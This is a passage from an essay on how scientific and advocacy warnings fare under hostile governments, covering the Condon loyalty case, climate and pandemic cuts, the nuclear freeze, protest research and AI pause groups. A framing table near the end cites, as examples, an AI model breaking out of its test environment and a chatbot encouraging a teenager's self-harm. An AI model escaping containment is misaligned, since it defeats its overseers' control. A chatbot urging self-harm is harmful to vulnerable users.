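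The atomic scientists won their clearest victory at home, against a bill in Congress that would have put atomic energy under military control, with strict secrecy. Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, describes how the physicists Edward Condon and Leo Szilard led the case against it. Condon, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, helped draft the alternative, the McMahon Act, which passed in August 1946 and set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. He had argued that secrecy could not preserve an American lead and would only breed suspicion abroad. But the act also cut Britain off from American nuclear data, as Laucht (2017) notes in *Transnational Professional Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War in Britain*.

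The larger aim of international control failed quickly. *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013) credits intense public pressure with getting President Truman, who had called the bomb "the greatest thing in history", to authorise the Baruch Plan for international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which allowed the United States to continue its own weapons research. Talks at the United Nations continued until 1948, but Laucht judges that international control had practically failed by the summer of 1946. No scientist's loyalty case had made national headlines by that summer.

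### The Condon case

In June 1946, as the House of Representatives began to debate the McMahon bill, its Committee on Un-American Activities investigated the scientists' movement at Oak Ridge. J. Parnell Thomas, a New Jersey Republican on the committee, had bitterly opposed civilian control. He wrote in a magazine that scientists had a weakness for joining Communist fronts, and on the House floor he hinted that Condon had lost his passport for sinister reasons in 1945, just before a trip to the Soviet Union. Army security officers had revoked it without any finding against Condon's loyalty. The bill passed despite Thomas's attacks and the committee's investigation.

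Thomas became chairman after the Republicans won the House that November. According to Wang, most congressmen disliked the committee, and Thomas needed a way to raise its standing. In March 1947 the *Washington Times-Herald* ran two articles, based on information from Thomas, about Condon's links to supposed front organisations. Thomas attacked Condon in another magazine in June, and in July the newspaper announced that the committee would summon him. Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman who had supported the scientists over the McMahon bill, rebutted the accusations on the House floor, and the matter seemed closed. Seven months later, on 1 March 1948, the committee published a report calling Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security."

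The committee did not accuse him of any unlawful act. It emphasized that his clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission was still pending, which was because of a backlog. It also quoted an FBI letter about his contact with an alleged spy but left out the next sentence, in which the FBI stated that nothing connected the contact with espionage. Someone, apparently in the Commerce Department, leaked the missing sentence to the press.

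Condon had about as good a defence as any scientist could hope for. The American Physical Society backed him within four days, and the National Academy of Sciences followed in May. About 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in his honour. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him. Truman refused to give Congress Condon's loyalty file, even after the chairman of the Republican National Committee mentioned impeachment. In September, Truman greeted him on stage and denounced smears against scientists. Two members of the committee lost their seats in November, and Thomas later went to prison for padding his payroll.

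Another committee member, Richard Vail, revived the charges in 1951, just as new rules obliged the Commerce Department to assess Condon's loyalty again. Condon left government that August for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works. The committee finally questioned him for six hours in September 1952 and found nothing new. In 1954 he obtained a clearance for naval work, but the Secretary of the Navy revoked it in October after a newspaper reported it. Vice President Nixon, who was campaigning, took credit for the revocation. By then four boards had cleared Condon, and he declined to go before a fifth. New York University then withdrew an offer to make him head of physics, amid rumours that it would lose federal money, and he did not find a permanent academic post until 1956.

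A clearance was never final, and accusers could repeat a charge with almost no consequences for themselves. Doing so could even help the committee get funding. Wang notes that the committee was seeking a record $200,000 for 1949, twice its previous budget, and that the House approved the money by an overwhelming majority although several members had just condemned the committee's treatment of Condon. One congressman said at the time that sensational charges against a public figure were a sure sign of a coming request for funds. The attacks of 1948, 1952 and 1954 also fell in election years, so the committee's calendar was a better guide to the next attack than Condon's behaviour.

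Thomas did much more damage to Condon, who had helped write the McMahon Act, than to the act itself. Condon's supporters feared a new attack on the law, but atomic energy was under the jurisdiction of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was far more powerful than Thomas's committee and jealously guarded its authority. The rivalry between the committees protected civilian control of atomic energy, although nobody had designed it to do so.

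### Passports, dismissals and fear

The State Department used passports in a similar way. In February 1952 it refused one to the chemist Linus Pauling, who wanted to attend a meeting in England on the structure of proteins, because his trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States," according to Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Pauling recalled two years of such trouble and officials who told him that his anti-Communist statements had not been strong enough. He was quarrelling with the Soviet Union at the time. The Federation of American Scientists (1951) told its members that the 1950 Internal Security Act had in effect kept a number of foreign scientists out of meetings in the United States.

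Dismissals were less common than people feared. The Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1951) reported that the board reviewing loyalty cases had counted only 308 firings under the federal programme by June 1951. But the board was about to reopen 848 old cases under a stricter standard, and the Commerce Department, Condon's employer, had reportedly removed 21 people outside the programme. Truman had appointed a commission to examine whether the loyalty procedures did more harm than good. A Senate committee stalled the commission by refusing its members a routine exemption from conflict-of-interest law, and eight commission members offered to resign.

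Many more people than those who lost jobs could see that a closed case might be reopened. According to a Pace University history page, Truman's 1947 loyalty order made scientists in federal employment afraid of being called Communists. Fear also damaged the movement from within. In July 1946, alarmed by the Oak Ridge investigation, the Federation's leaders dismissed Daniel Melcher, whose loyalty they doubted. Melcher ran the National Committee on Atomic Information, the movement's main body for public education, and thirteen of its fourteen staff members then resigned. Thomas had not asked for this, but it probably harmed the scientists' public work more than anything he had done so far.

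Robert Oppenheimer, the best-known of the atomic scientists, permanently lost his security clearance after a hearing in 1953–54, which Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* calls a humiliating show trial. Their movement had lost its mass support well before then.

### When fear of the Soviet Union took over

Meyer dates the end of the first wave of concern to when fear of the Soviet Union outstripped fear of nuclear war. That shift has no exact date, but it had almost certainly happened by January 1950, when Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb and the public overwhelmingly supported him. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb the previous August, and the Korean War began in June 1950. The scientists may have contributed to the shift. They had spent two years describing atomic war as vividly as they could, and many Americans concluded that their country needed more bombs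 than any other. Rabinowitch, who had taken part in the campaign, wrote in 1951 that scientists "have frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred."

Much of the evidence suggests that the movement would have declined even without the investigators. The Federation was already $10,000 in debt by September 1946, before Thomas became a committee chairman. The Emergency Committee stopped raising money in June 1948 because its members could no longer agree on what to ask for. Some wanted a world government, others trusted the United Nations, and others preferred an alliance of democracies. The 1951 newsletter shows an organisation that was barely active. It had hardly tried to recruit for a year and a half, had given up its building for two upstairs rooms and sold some of the furniture, and considered more than $600 in a month good news.

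Britain offers a partial comparison, because its atomic scientists had the same cause but no equivalent of Thomas. At its peak their association had about 140 full members and 500 associates. Its council could act only by unanimous agreement, some of its officers held government posts, and it sent statements on contentious subjects to the atomic energy authority for approval before publishing them. In 1948 *Nature* called its statement on international control "lamentably weak." The association dissolved in 1959 after falling membership and financial difficulties, according to the Science Museum Group's *Atomic Scientists Associations*. Laucht considers its insistence on neutrality one cause of its demise. The comparison isn't clean, since Whitehall distrusted the association too, but the British organisation closed despite being overly cautious, while the more political American one survived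 the decade.

So the loss of mass support would probably have happened anyway. It is fairer to blame the investigators for silencing particular people and for making self-censorship a habit among scientists who needed a clearance. A Communist-led petition against the bomb reportedly collected 2.5 million American signatures, and Wittner's history notes that the public often confused the independent groups with their Communist rivals. The Cold War created that confusion and Thomas's committee made it dangerous, so its effects are hard to attribute to either alone.

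Protest revived within a few years, beginning in 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Federation and the *Bulletin* had survived the interruption. In 1958 Pauling, by then able to travel, released a petition for a test ban with the names of 11,000 scientists, 2,875 of them American. Wittner also thinks that the first wave of protest left a stigma on the bomb that made it harder for governments to use again. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what governments would have done without the stigma.

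### Climate science: doubt and editing

Opponents of climate policy have appealed less to loyalty than to uncertainty. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a pattern that historians have found in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. An industry funds research that casts doubt on the danger, then argues in the press that the evidence is too thin to act on. A doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965 asked for reasonably positive evidence before any action. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time." Casper and colleagues present both statements alongside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against an AI safety bill in California, and ask readers to guess which is which.

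The exercise is clever, but similar wording proves little, because people with honest doubts would use the same words. Asking what evidence the doubter would accept is more useful. Seventeen researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence for AI policy offered four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, but Casper and colleagues found these so vague that existing reports arguably met them already. Another test is whether the doubter supports measures that would produce the missing evidence. Someone who rejects a rule for lack of data and also rejects a duty to report that data makes the question hard to settle.

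Under George W. Bush, officials added doubt about climate science to the government's own documents. Philip Cooney, chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, altered reports after scientists had finished them. He was not a scientist and had been a lobbyist for the American Petroleum Institute. Rick Piltz, who worked in the federal climate research programme, resigned in 2005 and gave the marked-up drafts to the *New York Times*. A House committee later counted at least 294 edits to a single strategic plan, of which 181 exaggerated or stressed uncertainties and 113 played down the human role in warming.

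A single editor might be an exception, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, tried to measure how common such interference was. In 2006 it sent questionnaires to more than 1,600 climate scientists at seven federal agencies, and 279 replied. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 46 percent had perceived or experienced pressure to remove phrases such as "climate change" from their work, and 43 percent had perceived or experienced edits that changed the meaning of a finding. Scientists with a grievance were surely more likely to reply, and "perceived" can include incidents they had only heard about. A more robust figure is the 150 who reported personally experiencing at least one incident in the previous five years. Even if no one who failed to reply had such an experience, that is about 9 percent of everyone who received the questionnaire.

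Despite this editing, American newspapers wrote more about climate change in Bush's second term than in his first, partly because of Hurricane Katrina, Al Gore's film and a major United Nations assessment in 2007. Coverage peaked again around the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, then fell steeply, even though President Obama accepted the science. It also fell in Britain and Germany. Hostility in Washington therefore can't explain the general rise and fall, but it affected what government scientists could contribute to the coverage and how much doubt appeared in official reports.

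### Canada's limits on its scientists

The same distinction is clearer in Canada. After Stephen Harper became prime minister in 2006, the environment ministry required its scientists to get approval before speaking to reporters. A leaked internal document later estimated that media coverage of the ministry's climate science had dropped by more than 80 percent. Newspapers in most rich countries, including Canada, were covering climate change heavily before the Copenhagen summit, so Canadians could still read about the subject but heard much less from government scientists. The general interest in climate change would have increased coverage of the ministry's work, so the approval rules are the most likely reason it fell.

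In 2013 the scientists' union surveyed 15,398 federal scientists, of whom 4,069 responded. Ninety percent felt that they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 24 percent had been directly asked to omit or alter information for non-scientific reasons. These results need some caution because the union was in conflict with the government. But when it asked again in 2017, two years after Harper lost office and his successor lifted the restrictions, the share who felt unable to speak freely had fallen to 53 percent. The drop gives a rough idea of how much one government's hostility had added to the problem. The remaining 53 percent may reflect how large bureaucracies restrain their scientists under any government, or how long people take to believe that a rule has gone.

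Harper's government also cut funding. It closed the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, an advisory body, and one minister complained that taxpayers should not have to fund its reports in favour of a carbon tax. It also stopped funding the Experimental Lakes Area, a group of lakes in Ontario where scientists had studied pollution since the 1960s. The province and an independent institute took over the lakes, and the research continued. No one saved the Round Table, perhaps because its value had come mainly from its official status.

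### American measures in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration used several of these methods at once. In April 2025 it dismissed the roughly 400 volunteers writing the next National Climate Assessment, a report that a 1990 law requires every four years. That summer the website with the earlier assessments went offline. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of disasters that cost a billion dollars or more. In July the Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five researchers, all known for doubting the mainstream view, and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. In January 2026 the president ordered the country's withdrawal from the United Nations climate convention and its scientific panel. The Environmental Protection Agency made its repeal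 final in February, relying mainly on a legal argument about what the Clean Air Act allows.

Officials spent less effort than in the Bush years on editing sentences and more on removing people and publications. Removals are easier to see than edits, and outsiders responded within months. More than 85 scientists wrote a rebuttal of over 400 pages to the Energy Department's review. The National Academies reviewed the evidence at their own expense and concluded that the case for the 2009 finding was stronger than before. Climate Central, a non-profit, hired the scientist who had run the disaster database and relaunched the database in October 2025. These efforts preserved the information, but they did not stop the repeal or save the regulation that had been based on that information.

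News coverage is again a poor measure of the damage. Climate stories had been declining in many countries since about 2021, well before the change of government in Washington, as the pandemic, wars and inflation took up space. Competition for news space does not explain the cancelled assessment or the lost database.

### Pandemic preparedness: decline without an enemy

Pandemic preparedness, by contrast, had almost no opponents for most of its history. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2019, after each party had controlled the White House and Congress, the sum had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half the original amount after inflation.

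Funding for particular outbreaks rose and fell even more abruptly. In December 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, part of it to help other countries detect new diseases over five years. As the five years ran out, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention prepared to scale back its work in 39 of 49 countries. The programme had an expiry date, so no one had to attack it. In September 2021, with Covid-19 still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion plan for future pandemics, but Congress funded very little of it.

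The White House office for pandemic preparedness has a similar history. Bill Clinton set one up, George W. Bush closed it and then reopened it after the attacks of 2001, and Barack Obama's staff folded it into other offices in 2009 and created a new directorate after the Ebola outbreak. In 2018 Donald Trump's national security adviser merged that directorate into another. Critics called this a closure, but a former official said most of the staff and duties had remained. Joe Biden restored the directorate. Given what Bush and Obama had done, the 2018 merger looks more like a habit of new administrations than an attack on pandemic preparedness.

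By summer 2025, the permanent White House pandemic office that Congress had created had no director and almost no staff. In August, the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. justified this by disputing that the vaccines worked well against respiratory viruses. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

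These cuts differed from ordinary neglect, which is slow, affects the whole budget and usually comes without an explanation. They were sudden, stopped work that was under way, and came with a stated objection to the technology or the institution. Britain shows how much decline to expect without such objections. Its Labour government supported the World Health Organization and the pandemic agreement that member states adopted in May 2025, but that February it had announced a cut in foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income. Global health funding would therefore have shrunk even without hostile governments, but the vaccine cancellations and the American withdrawal probably would not have happened under a government that was merely short of money.

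Some of the work was already beyond the control of any one government. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which several governments and foundations launched in 2017 after the Ebola epidemic, funds vaccines against diseases for which companies have no market. If one donor withdraws, the coalition can continue with less money.

### Recognising hostility early

The table lists the early signs alongside what kept each warning on the agenda. A single sign can have a harmless explanation, as it often did in pandemic preparedness.

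| Form of hostility | Early sign | What kept the warning going |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Leaked stories about one person in a friendly newspaper, often before an election or a committee's budget request. For Condon they came a year ahead. | Scientific societies that spoke up within days, and a rival committee that protected the law. Condon himself still left government. |
| Withdrawn money | A grant with a fixed end date and no successor, or a cancellation midway that comes with an objection to the subject. | Funders in more than one country, as with epidemic vaccines, or a province and an institute, as with the Canadian lakes. |
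| Edited or deleted words | A political appointee makes changes after the scientists have signed off, or new rules require approval for interviews. | Dated drafts that an insider had kept, and copies of the data outside government. |
| Closed offices | The director's post stays empty, or officials announce a merger without saying who inherits each duty. | An outside organisation that hired the person who knew the work. A law alone did not keep the pandemic office staffed. |
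| Demands for ever more proof | Nobody will say what evidence would be enough, or the same people oppose collecting it. | Reviews by bodies that can publish without the government's permission, such as the National Academies. |

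## The nuclear freeze, and the choice between public protest and inside work

Official hostility can also make a campaign larger. When the Reagan administration set aside the warning about nuclear winter in 1985, it had already faced one of the largest disarmament movements in American history for four years, and its own policies partly explain the movement's size. The movement wanted a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Arms control researchers and peace activists had developed the idea in the late 1970s, during Jimmy Carter's presidency.

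### A simple demand

In the autumn of 1980, voters in western Massachusetts approved the freeze in nonbinding local ballots, in districts that also voted for Ronald Reagan. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) dates the campaign's momentum from those ballots. They took place before Reagan took office, so he cannot have created the campaign, but he made it much bigger. Meyer describes how Reagan's defence secretary, Weinberger, dropped the 1970s goal of a "sufficient" arsenal and told Congress that the country needed to be able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. Reagan also gave senior posts to people who had fought the SALT II treaty. Arms control specialists lost their audience inside government, and some turned to the public, as losing factions tend to do. Their expertise made the campaign harder to dismiss as naive.

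People could understand the demand for a freeze without knowing anything about missiles. It applied to the Soviet Union as well, which made it harder to call pro-Soviet, although Reagan tried to do so. Over the next two years, voters in nine states and dozens of cities approved similar ballot measures, with more than 11 million people voting in favour in 1982 alone. Eleven state legislatures and more than 200 city councils endorsed the freeze. In June 1982, about a million people marched to Central Park in New York.

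According to Cortright, support for a freeze stood at 70 percent or more from the first time pollsters asked. Since most Americans already agreed with the campaign, its task was to make the issue more important to them, and marches and ballots are well suited to that.

The organisers had planned to build local support before seeking action in Washington, but members of Congress introduced resolutions before the organisers were ready. Over 15 months of amendments, the text grew from 16 lines to 152, and a call for an immediate halt became a request that the president decide "when and how" to have one. The House passed the nonbinding resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected it. Leon Panetta, a Democratic congressman, told his colleagues that hawks and doves alike could "interpret anything you want in this resolution."

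### What changed and what did not

Reagan changed his language first. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) recounts that he had suggested the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but later told the protesters "I'm with you." In his State of the Union address of January 1984, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Arms talks changed more slowly. Under pressure from Congress, the administration accepted a more flexible negotiating position in late 1983, but Soviet negotiators walked out that November, when NATO's new missiles began to arrive in Europe. In January 1985 the two governments agreed to restart talks.

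Military spending kept rising, and NATO deployed the missiles despite protests by millions of Europeans. The main exception was the MX, a missile with ten warheads. By 1985 Congress had cut the number from the originally planned 200 to 50.

These partial gains made it harder to draw large crowds to protests, as Meyer says concessions do. By 1984 Reagan was calling nuclear war unwinnable, the House had passed a measure called a freeze, and the remaining disputes were about the number of MX missiles or the size of permitted tests. Reagan ran for re-election partly as a peace candidate, an obvious case of co-option. His Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale, had endorsed the freeze and lost heavily. The historian Henry Maar judges that the defeat did the Freeze Campaign "irreparable damage."

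Cortright disagrees with Maar. In 1985 activists collected more than a million signatures in three months for a halt to nuclear tests, and the membership of several peace organisations peaked in 1986. That August the House voted 234 to 155 to stop funding all but the smallest tests, but the Senate did not. Both historians can be right, because Maar describes a particular campaign and Cortright describes the wider movement. Reassurance seems to have reduced attendance at protests several years before it affected the people who paid dues and wrote to Congress.

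### How much credit the movement deserves

The best evidence for the movement's influence is that Reagan softened his language after the campaign's peak but before Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, so Gorbachev cannot explain the change. Harrison also quotes a private remark from 1983, when Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This remark is better evidence than a speech because Reagan had no audience to please.

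But Reagan had other reasons. He already disliked nuclear weapons, the autumn of 1983 had brought a serious war scare, and 1984 was an election year. Negotiations remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev came to power, which suggests that the treaties after 1985 owed more to him. Cortright also took part in the movement, and police arrested him at a protest at the Nevada test site, so he has an interest in how its influence is judged. Interviews and memoirs are unlikely to settle how much influence it had because, as Meyer points out, officials prefer to claim the credit themselves. There is therefore a fairly good case that the movement influenced rhetoric, but a much weaker one that it influenced treaties.

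Harrison tried to quantify the influence of protests, which he defined as the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. He estimated that the freeze protests' influence was 20 to 40 percentage points on Reagan's shift and 5 to 15 on the treaties that followed. Of his other estimates, the lowest was 1 to 15 points, for Sweden's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and the highest was 40 to 70, for certain British climate targets after the protests of 2019.

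These estimates are one author's judgements after a few hours of reading on each case, and he has taken part in AI protests himself. He calls the ranges confidence intervals, but he didn't calculate them statistically. He chose technologies that somebody had managed to restrain, so his list can't show how often protest fails. His estimates are lower when an outcome depends on other governments, and that pattern is still plausible. For CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, he gives protest 5 to 25 points for national bans and 1 to 10 for stricter international rules.

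### Access or pressure

Advocates today can work inside institutions, by advising officials, drafting rules or taking government jobs, or they can organise the public. Inside work allows precise requests and needs few people, but a new government can end it. People worried about AI have mostly chosen inside work. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists some results: President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and safety requirements in the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its act, but the British institute survived a change of governing party.

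People can protest without being invited, so protest remains possible when officials have stopped listening. It can also provoke opposition, especially when it is disruptive. The British group Just Stop Oil blocked roads and interrupted sports events from 2022 to 2025 to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) analysed press coverage and opinion surveys. In April 2023 a lawful march by another climate group drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, yet Just Stop Oil's small actions got more coverage that month.

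Civil unrest was the most common subject label for articles about Just Stop Oil in a news database. The *Daily Mail* called the activists "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles about them. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the group made new licences a more prominent issue and did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's climate targets. They found it harder to judge the group's effect on support for the climate movement and on the government's treatment of protesters. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison.

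### Whether radicals help moderates

A radical wing might help moderate groups by making them look reasonable (a positive radical flank effect) or hurt them by association (a negative one). The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970 and found a positive effect, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). But donations alone can't rule out the possibility that groups turned radical because moderates were already attracting the money.

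Experiments can test how radicals affect support for a movement, because the researchers decide who reads about them. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described two groups in the same movement to each participant. The first group used either peaceful tactics or radical ones, such as blocking traffic and damaging property, while the description of the second, moderate group stayed the same. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used invented newspaper articles in *The Radical Flank*. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compared four kinds of protest in a preregistered French survey, whose design the researchers fixed in advance. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) and *Out of the labs and into the streets* report on related experiments about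 the cause as a whole.

| Study | Participants | Effect on the disruptive group | Effect on moderates or the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 people online, in two experiments on animal rights and climate | Support fell by about half a standard deviation in the animal rights experiment | Support for moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 people, representative of France | Support fell, and fell further as the tactics grew more extreme | No gain for moderates, and less support for climate policies |
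| Dasch and colleagues | 485 people for a British campaign, 455 for an American one | Support fell in the American experiment | Support for moderates rose in the British experiment |
| Anthropocene Magazine | 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK | People thought worse of the activists | No evidence of harm to the wider climate movement |
| *Out of the labs and into the streets* | A large US sample, representative by age and sex | Less support for activists who broke the law than for marchers | No difference in support for the policy they wanted |

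An effect of 0.14 standard deviations is small. About 54 percent of the time, a person who had read about radicals would support the moderates more strongly than a person who had not. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues also concede that presenting two groups in quick succession may encourage people to contrast them. The French result is better evidence about public opinion because the sample was larger and representative. Donors and officials may still react differently from survey respondents because they often want somebody moderate to deal with, which would fit Haines's finding.

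In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda pursued by peaceful means greatly reduced support for the group that held it but had no clear effect on support for the moderates. A lawful group that demands a halt to advanced AI may therefore lose support itself while doing little harm to the popularity of more moderate organisations.

We can learn little from these experiments about attacks on people. History is the better guide there, although it is harder to interpret. *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention* cites research that links violent protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 to negative coverage and to a shift of white voters towards the Republicans.

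### Protest against AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants to halt development of the most advanced AI and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, founded in 2024, favoured civil disobedience. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Stop AI's two founders had come from PauseAI, and that Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, says she expelled them over tactics.

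In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of Stop AI's founders was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. During an internal dispute, he had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year. On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary weapon, and police arrested a 20-year-old man.

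Both groups condemned the attack. PauseAI acknowledged in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years. It said that none contained an explicit call to violence, that moderators had warned him about one, and that he had never held a role or attended an event. Common Dreams reported that Stop AI first said that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody ever associated with the group was involved. Within days it added that the suspect had once joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Neither group's account suggests that it encouraged him, but Stop AI would have done better to check its forum before issuing a denial.

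Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. PauseAI argues instead that frightened people are more likely to act alone if they have no organised, peaceful outlet. One arrest can't show which is right. The suspect had encountered both organisations, so contact with a peaceful group is no guarantee, but the groups did enforce their rules when he tested them. Both arguments support moderating the forums, vetting volunteers, and giving people lawful work to do. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a non-profit that recruits people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was time to think about how to prevent extremism, though he did not think it fair to blame the AI safety community.

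The case for a mass movement is partly that inside work has proved fragile and partly that the industry can outspend its critics. Transformer reports that a network of pro-AI political funds launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says that a pause is already popular and needs only organised pressure. If he is right, AI campaigners are in a similar position to the nuclear freeze campaign in 1981, when the public agreed with it but gave the issue little priority.

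The writer Anton Leicht opposes a broad movement because he expects it to settle on crude or unworkable proposals and to get serious organisations associated with people officials regard as cranks. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks experts underestimate the public's ability to follow complex subjects. She accepts that polarisation is a reasonable worry, and wonders whether groups with such different complaints could agree on a single goal.

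The protests of autumn 2026 give Leicht and Rogers some support. On 20 October the group Irreplaceable organised a national walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now." According to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*, the organisers demanded a pause on new AI development until the public has more say, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections. The students in Florida talked mainly about surveillance and jobs. Speakers in Colorado raised cheating, the environment and data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. In Boston, a teachers' union demanded "educators, not ed-tech," as Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Women's March and the Sunrise Movement among the partners, which will not reassure many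 conservatives.

Like the walkout, the nuclear freeze was a broad coalition, but its members asked for the same thing. A government could satisfy many of the walkout's participants by limiting data centres or classroom software, without doing anything about extinction. PauseAI's British branch keeps a narrower focus. At its London march in November 2026, protesters spoke directly about human extinction, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The march drew hundreds of people, as did a broader march for regulation on 5 December, described in News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither group has yet shown that its approach can attract large crowds.

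### When each approach fits

Inside work is the better choice while officials still act on advice. Advocates should judge this by which decisions their last few meetings changed, because officials can agree to meet without acting on what they hear. Inside work also suits requests too technical for a public protest, such as how to test a model or verify a treaty. It quickly loses value when a new government removes the officials who listened, so before the election, advocates who depend on one administration need to find another way to influence policy.

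Protest makes more sense once that access has gone, if several other conditions also hold. Most people should already agree with the demand, because marches are better at drawing attention to an issue than at changing minds. The demand should be short and should answer the obvious objection that a rival country will carry on. The organisers should be able to influence somebody who can act without the president's goodwill, such as Congress, which controls spending. They also need enough discipline to keep the protests nonviolent.

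The nuclear freeze campaign went from its first local ballots to a majority in the House in about two and a half years, so the objection that protest is too slow is weaker than it may seem. But the campaign did not win a binding freeze. Campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a year or two would have less time, and would have to combine marches with proposals that insiders had already drafted.

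Public protest and inside work can go on at once, preferably in separate organisations. Meyer notes that peace groups deliberately divided the work this way in an earlier period, when the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy handled conventional politics and the Committee for Non-violent Action handled direct action. A scientist who advises a ministry can then keep her access when protesters block its entrance, although officials may still hold the protest against her.

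## Choosing which parts of the message to keep and which to change

A speaker at a march and an adviser in a ministry need different words for the same danger, and both may need to change them after an election. Jess Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* illustrates this with a series of international summits on AI. Britain hosted the first, in November 2023, as the AI Safety Summit. The Paris summit in early 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." India called the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

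A new name doesn't always mean the work has stopped. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and continued testing the most capable models. But after three or four changes of vocabulary, an advocate who follows each one can end up with a message that no longer mentions the original danger.

### A fixed core and variable parts

Before adapting the message, advocates should write down the part that must not change. It needs only three statements: what could happen, how likely it is, and what would reduce the risk. For AI, the first might be that systems nobody can control could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. The third might be that independent experts should test the most capable systems before release, and that governments should be able to stop the ones that fail.

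The likelihood is probably the most tempting of the three to adjust. Shulman and Thornley cite two figures for AI in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk at 10 percent over the next century, while the median respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave 5 percent for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. An advocate can reasonably cite either figure, or both, but shouldn't give 10 percent to a rally and 5 percent to a treasury. If new evidence changes the estimate, the advocate should update every version of the message at once.

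The reason to care, the example, the speaker and the first request can vary with the audience. The table shows how three invented versions could share the core above.

| Variable part | Finance ministry | Conservative legislator interested in defence | Parents' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to care | A disaster would cost far more than preventing it | An attacker, or an AI that escapes control, could disable the power grid | Companies are selling children products that they don't fully understand |
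| Example | The economic cost of Covid-19 | A model that broke out of its test environment | A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself |
| Speaker | A budget economist | A retired officer | A paediatrician |
| First request | Pay for government testing of AI models | Require companies to report dangerous incidents | Require companies to report dangerous incidents |

An advocate's first request can be much smaller than the policy she eventually wants, as long as she doesn't present it as sufficient. She should also state the core of the message in every version, even if only in one sentence near the end.

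### Proposals that serve a government's other goals

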